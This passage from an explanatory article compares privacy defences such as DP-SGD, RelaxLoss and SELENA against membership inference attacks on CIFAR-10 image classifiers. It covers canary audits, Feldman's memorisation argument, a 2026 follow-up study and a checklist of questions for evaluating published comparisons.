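The developer gives up the meaningful guarantee that distinguishes differential privacy from regularisation and knowledge distillation. A stronger attack could expose the 88% baseline, and no theorem usefully limits the damage. Calling such a model "differentially private" would be technically true but badly misleading. The tests covered only attackers who see the final model, so the results don't extend to federated learning or published checkpoints.

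Nobody knows exactly why the baseline works so well. Clipping is a likely reason, because it limits each record's influence separately, which RelaxLoss doesn't do. But the 91% baseline also made only 16 passes over the data, compared with 200 for the undefended model, and short training limits memorisation by itself. The experiment didn't include an ordinary model stopped early at 88% or 91% accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of clipping from that of the short schedule. Aerni and colleagues call for a theory of how much DP-SGD leaks on natural data, which might make some of this protection provable.

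### How far the result can be trusted

The sizes of the gaps at 88% accuracy are well beyond any plausible sampling error. The doubts concern what the experiment compared.

The defences were not tuned quite equally. DP-SGD used the best available recipe, while HAMP and RelaxLoss ran without augmentation, as in their original papers. With augmentation, RelaxLoss would probably have been more accurate, and Aerni and colleagues could then have raised its loss threshold more before accuracy fell to the 88% limit. This might narrow the gap, but the gap is a factor of 27. The study also left out some strong candidates, including MIST and the combined regularisation that Jebreel and colleagues later tested.

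The canaries are artificial, and Aerni and colleagues checked them against the most exposed real image only for undefended models. For defended models, the canaries could be too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. SELENA's TPR of 52.7% depends on mislabelled images that have a copy elsewhere in the data. Without copies, its TPR was 13.8%, not far above the 91% baseline's 9.5%, and SELENA was more accurate. Someone whose dataset contains no near-duplicates could reasonably prefer SELENA.

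DP-SGD, however, may have been tested too leniently. Aerni and colleagues knew of no adapted attack that beats LiRA on the final DP-SGD model, and the audits by Modi and colleagues suggest that stronger canaries exist.

The most serious limit of DP-SGD is accuracy. Raising its accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased its canary TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%. Data-free distillation had a TPR of 72.2% at 91.8% accuracy, so DP-SGD's advantage at equal accuracy fell from a factor of several to about nine points. SELENA was more accurate and less leaky than the 91.8% DP-SGD model. DP-SGD is therefore no useful help to a developer who needs 92% or 93% on CIFAR-10 without public data, and the other defences help little because each exposes about half of the canaries or more.

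### Why the last points of accuracy leak

The sudden rise may have a fundamental cause. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when data is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare kinds of record make up a large share of it, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 50,000 training images are each the only example of their kind, and that each kind makes up one in 50,000 of the images the model will see later. The common images contain nothing useful for classifying these kinds. The model can classify similar images correctly if it memorises the label of each lone example, but otherwise it may get up to 2% of future images wrong, which is about the difference in accuracy between the 92% attempt and the undefended model.

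Memorising a lone example also exposes it to LiRA. A training algorithm cannot distinguish a lone example that is rare but correct from one that is mislabelled, so a model that memorises the rare examples will tend to memorise the mislabelled ones too.

Aerni and colleagues offer this as a possible but unproven explanation for their results. The theorem doesn't establish how many CIFAR-10 images are rare in this sense. One method's failure at 92% is also weak evidence that every method must fail there, and Aerni and colleagues describe a formal statement as an open question. Pretraining on a large public dataset could change this conclusion, because it may supply other examples of the same rare kinds.

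The regularisation results of Jebreel and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their combined recipe removed most of the leakage that LiRA found in a CIFAR-10 network. The network still reached 94.1% accuracy, more than any defended model in the matched experiment.

The two findings don't conflict. Feldman's argument requires only a small minority of records to be exposed, and LiRA still identified 2.7% of about 25,000 members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is several hundred records. Heavy augmentation can stop a model from memorising ordinary images, which it didn't need to memorise, while leaving rare images as exposed as before. Data-free distillation had a similar effect.

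Jebreel and colleagues didn't test whether the regularised network protects canaries. If it protected them at 94% accuracy, that would undermine the suggestion by Aerni and colleagues that no defence can protect the most exposed records at such high accuracy. Even then, the result wouldn't contradict Feldman's theorem if the canaries were mislabelled images, because memorising a wrong label doesn't help a model classify new data.

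For ordinary records, strong regularisation may well be the better choice. Another network in the Jebreel study had a TPR of 1.2% at 93.2% accuracy, compared with 2.2% at 91.1% for DP-SGD in the matched experiment. But the two studies used different networks and different numbers of shadow models, and Jebreel's models were trained on half as many images, so confirming the ranking would require testing both methods under the same conditions.

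### The September 2026 test

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, repeated part of the experiment on more data. They used the networks and training recipes of Aerni and colleagues to train undefended, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD models on three image collections. The third, CINIC-10, has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They removed the images the two share and cut CINIC-10 to the same size. Each of the nine settings had 64 models and 500 mislabelled canaries. The table gives the TPR of offline LiRA at an FPR of 0.1%.

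| Dataset | No defence | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 13.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 91.3% | 78.5% | 4.4% |

DP-SGD exposed 6 to 18 times fewer canaries than RelaxLoss on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, RelaxLoss gave the canaries almost no protection. So DP-SGD's advantage over RelaxLoss isn't limited to CIFAR-10.

The wider claim has weaker support. Rita and colleagues report no test accuracies, so readers can't check whether the models were equally accurate. They used only mislabelled canaries, which may understate what DP-SGD leaks, and tested none of the distillation defences. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original experiment, so this isn't an independent replication.

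Their main subject was a new attack for auditors who don't have the compute to train shadow models. It queries the target model on images similar to the canary, taken from the test set or an image generator, and uses those scores in place of the scores of OUT models. The strongest version also needs a copy of the model from early in training, before it had memorised much. On CIFAR-10 this version found 85.0% of the canaries in undefended models, 21.5% with RelaxLoss and 2.5% with DP-SGD.

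The older attack uses one threshold for all records and needs no shadow models. It found 23.4% of the canaries in the undefended CIFAR-10 models, 1.1% with RelaxLoss and 0.7% with DP-SGD. An evaluator using only this attack would have concluded that RelaxLoss protects about as well as DP-SGD. But offline LiRA found more than five times as many canaries in the same RelaxLoss models as in the DP-SGD models.

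### Questions for a published comparison

A reader can test most published rankings with a few questions:

1. How accurate was each defended model, and would anyone deploy the least accurate one? If the DP-SGD baseline is 20 points behind, the comparison says little about DP-SGD.
2. Does the ranking hold at a second accuracy target, a point or two higher?
3. Did every defence use the same type of network and the same number of training records?
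4. Which defences had additional data, labelled or not, and did anyone attack those records?
5. How many settings did the researchers try for their own method, and how many for each rival?
6. Is there an ordinary model with strong augmentation, and another stopped early at the same accuracy?
7. Did the attacker know the defence and train shadow models with it? Did the attack do at least as well as the gap attack?
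8. Do the leakage figures include canaries suited to each defence, and how many false alarms lie behind them?
9. If a model has an ε, is it small enough to limit a real attack, or did the researchers use DP-SGD as an empirical defence?
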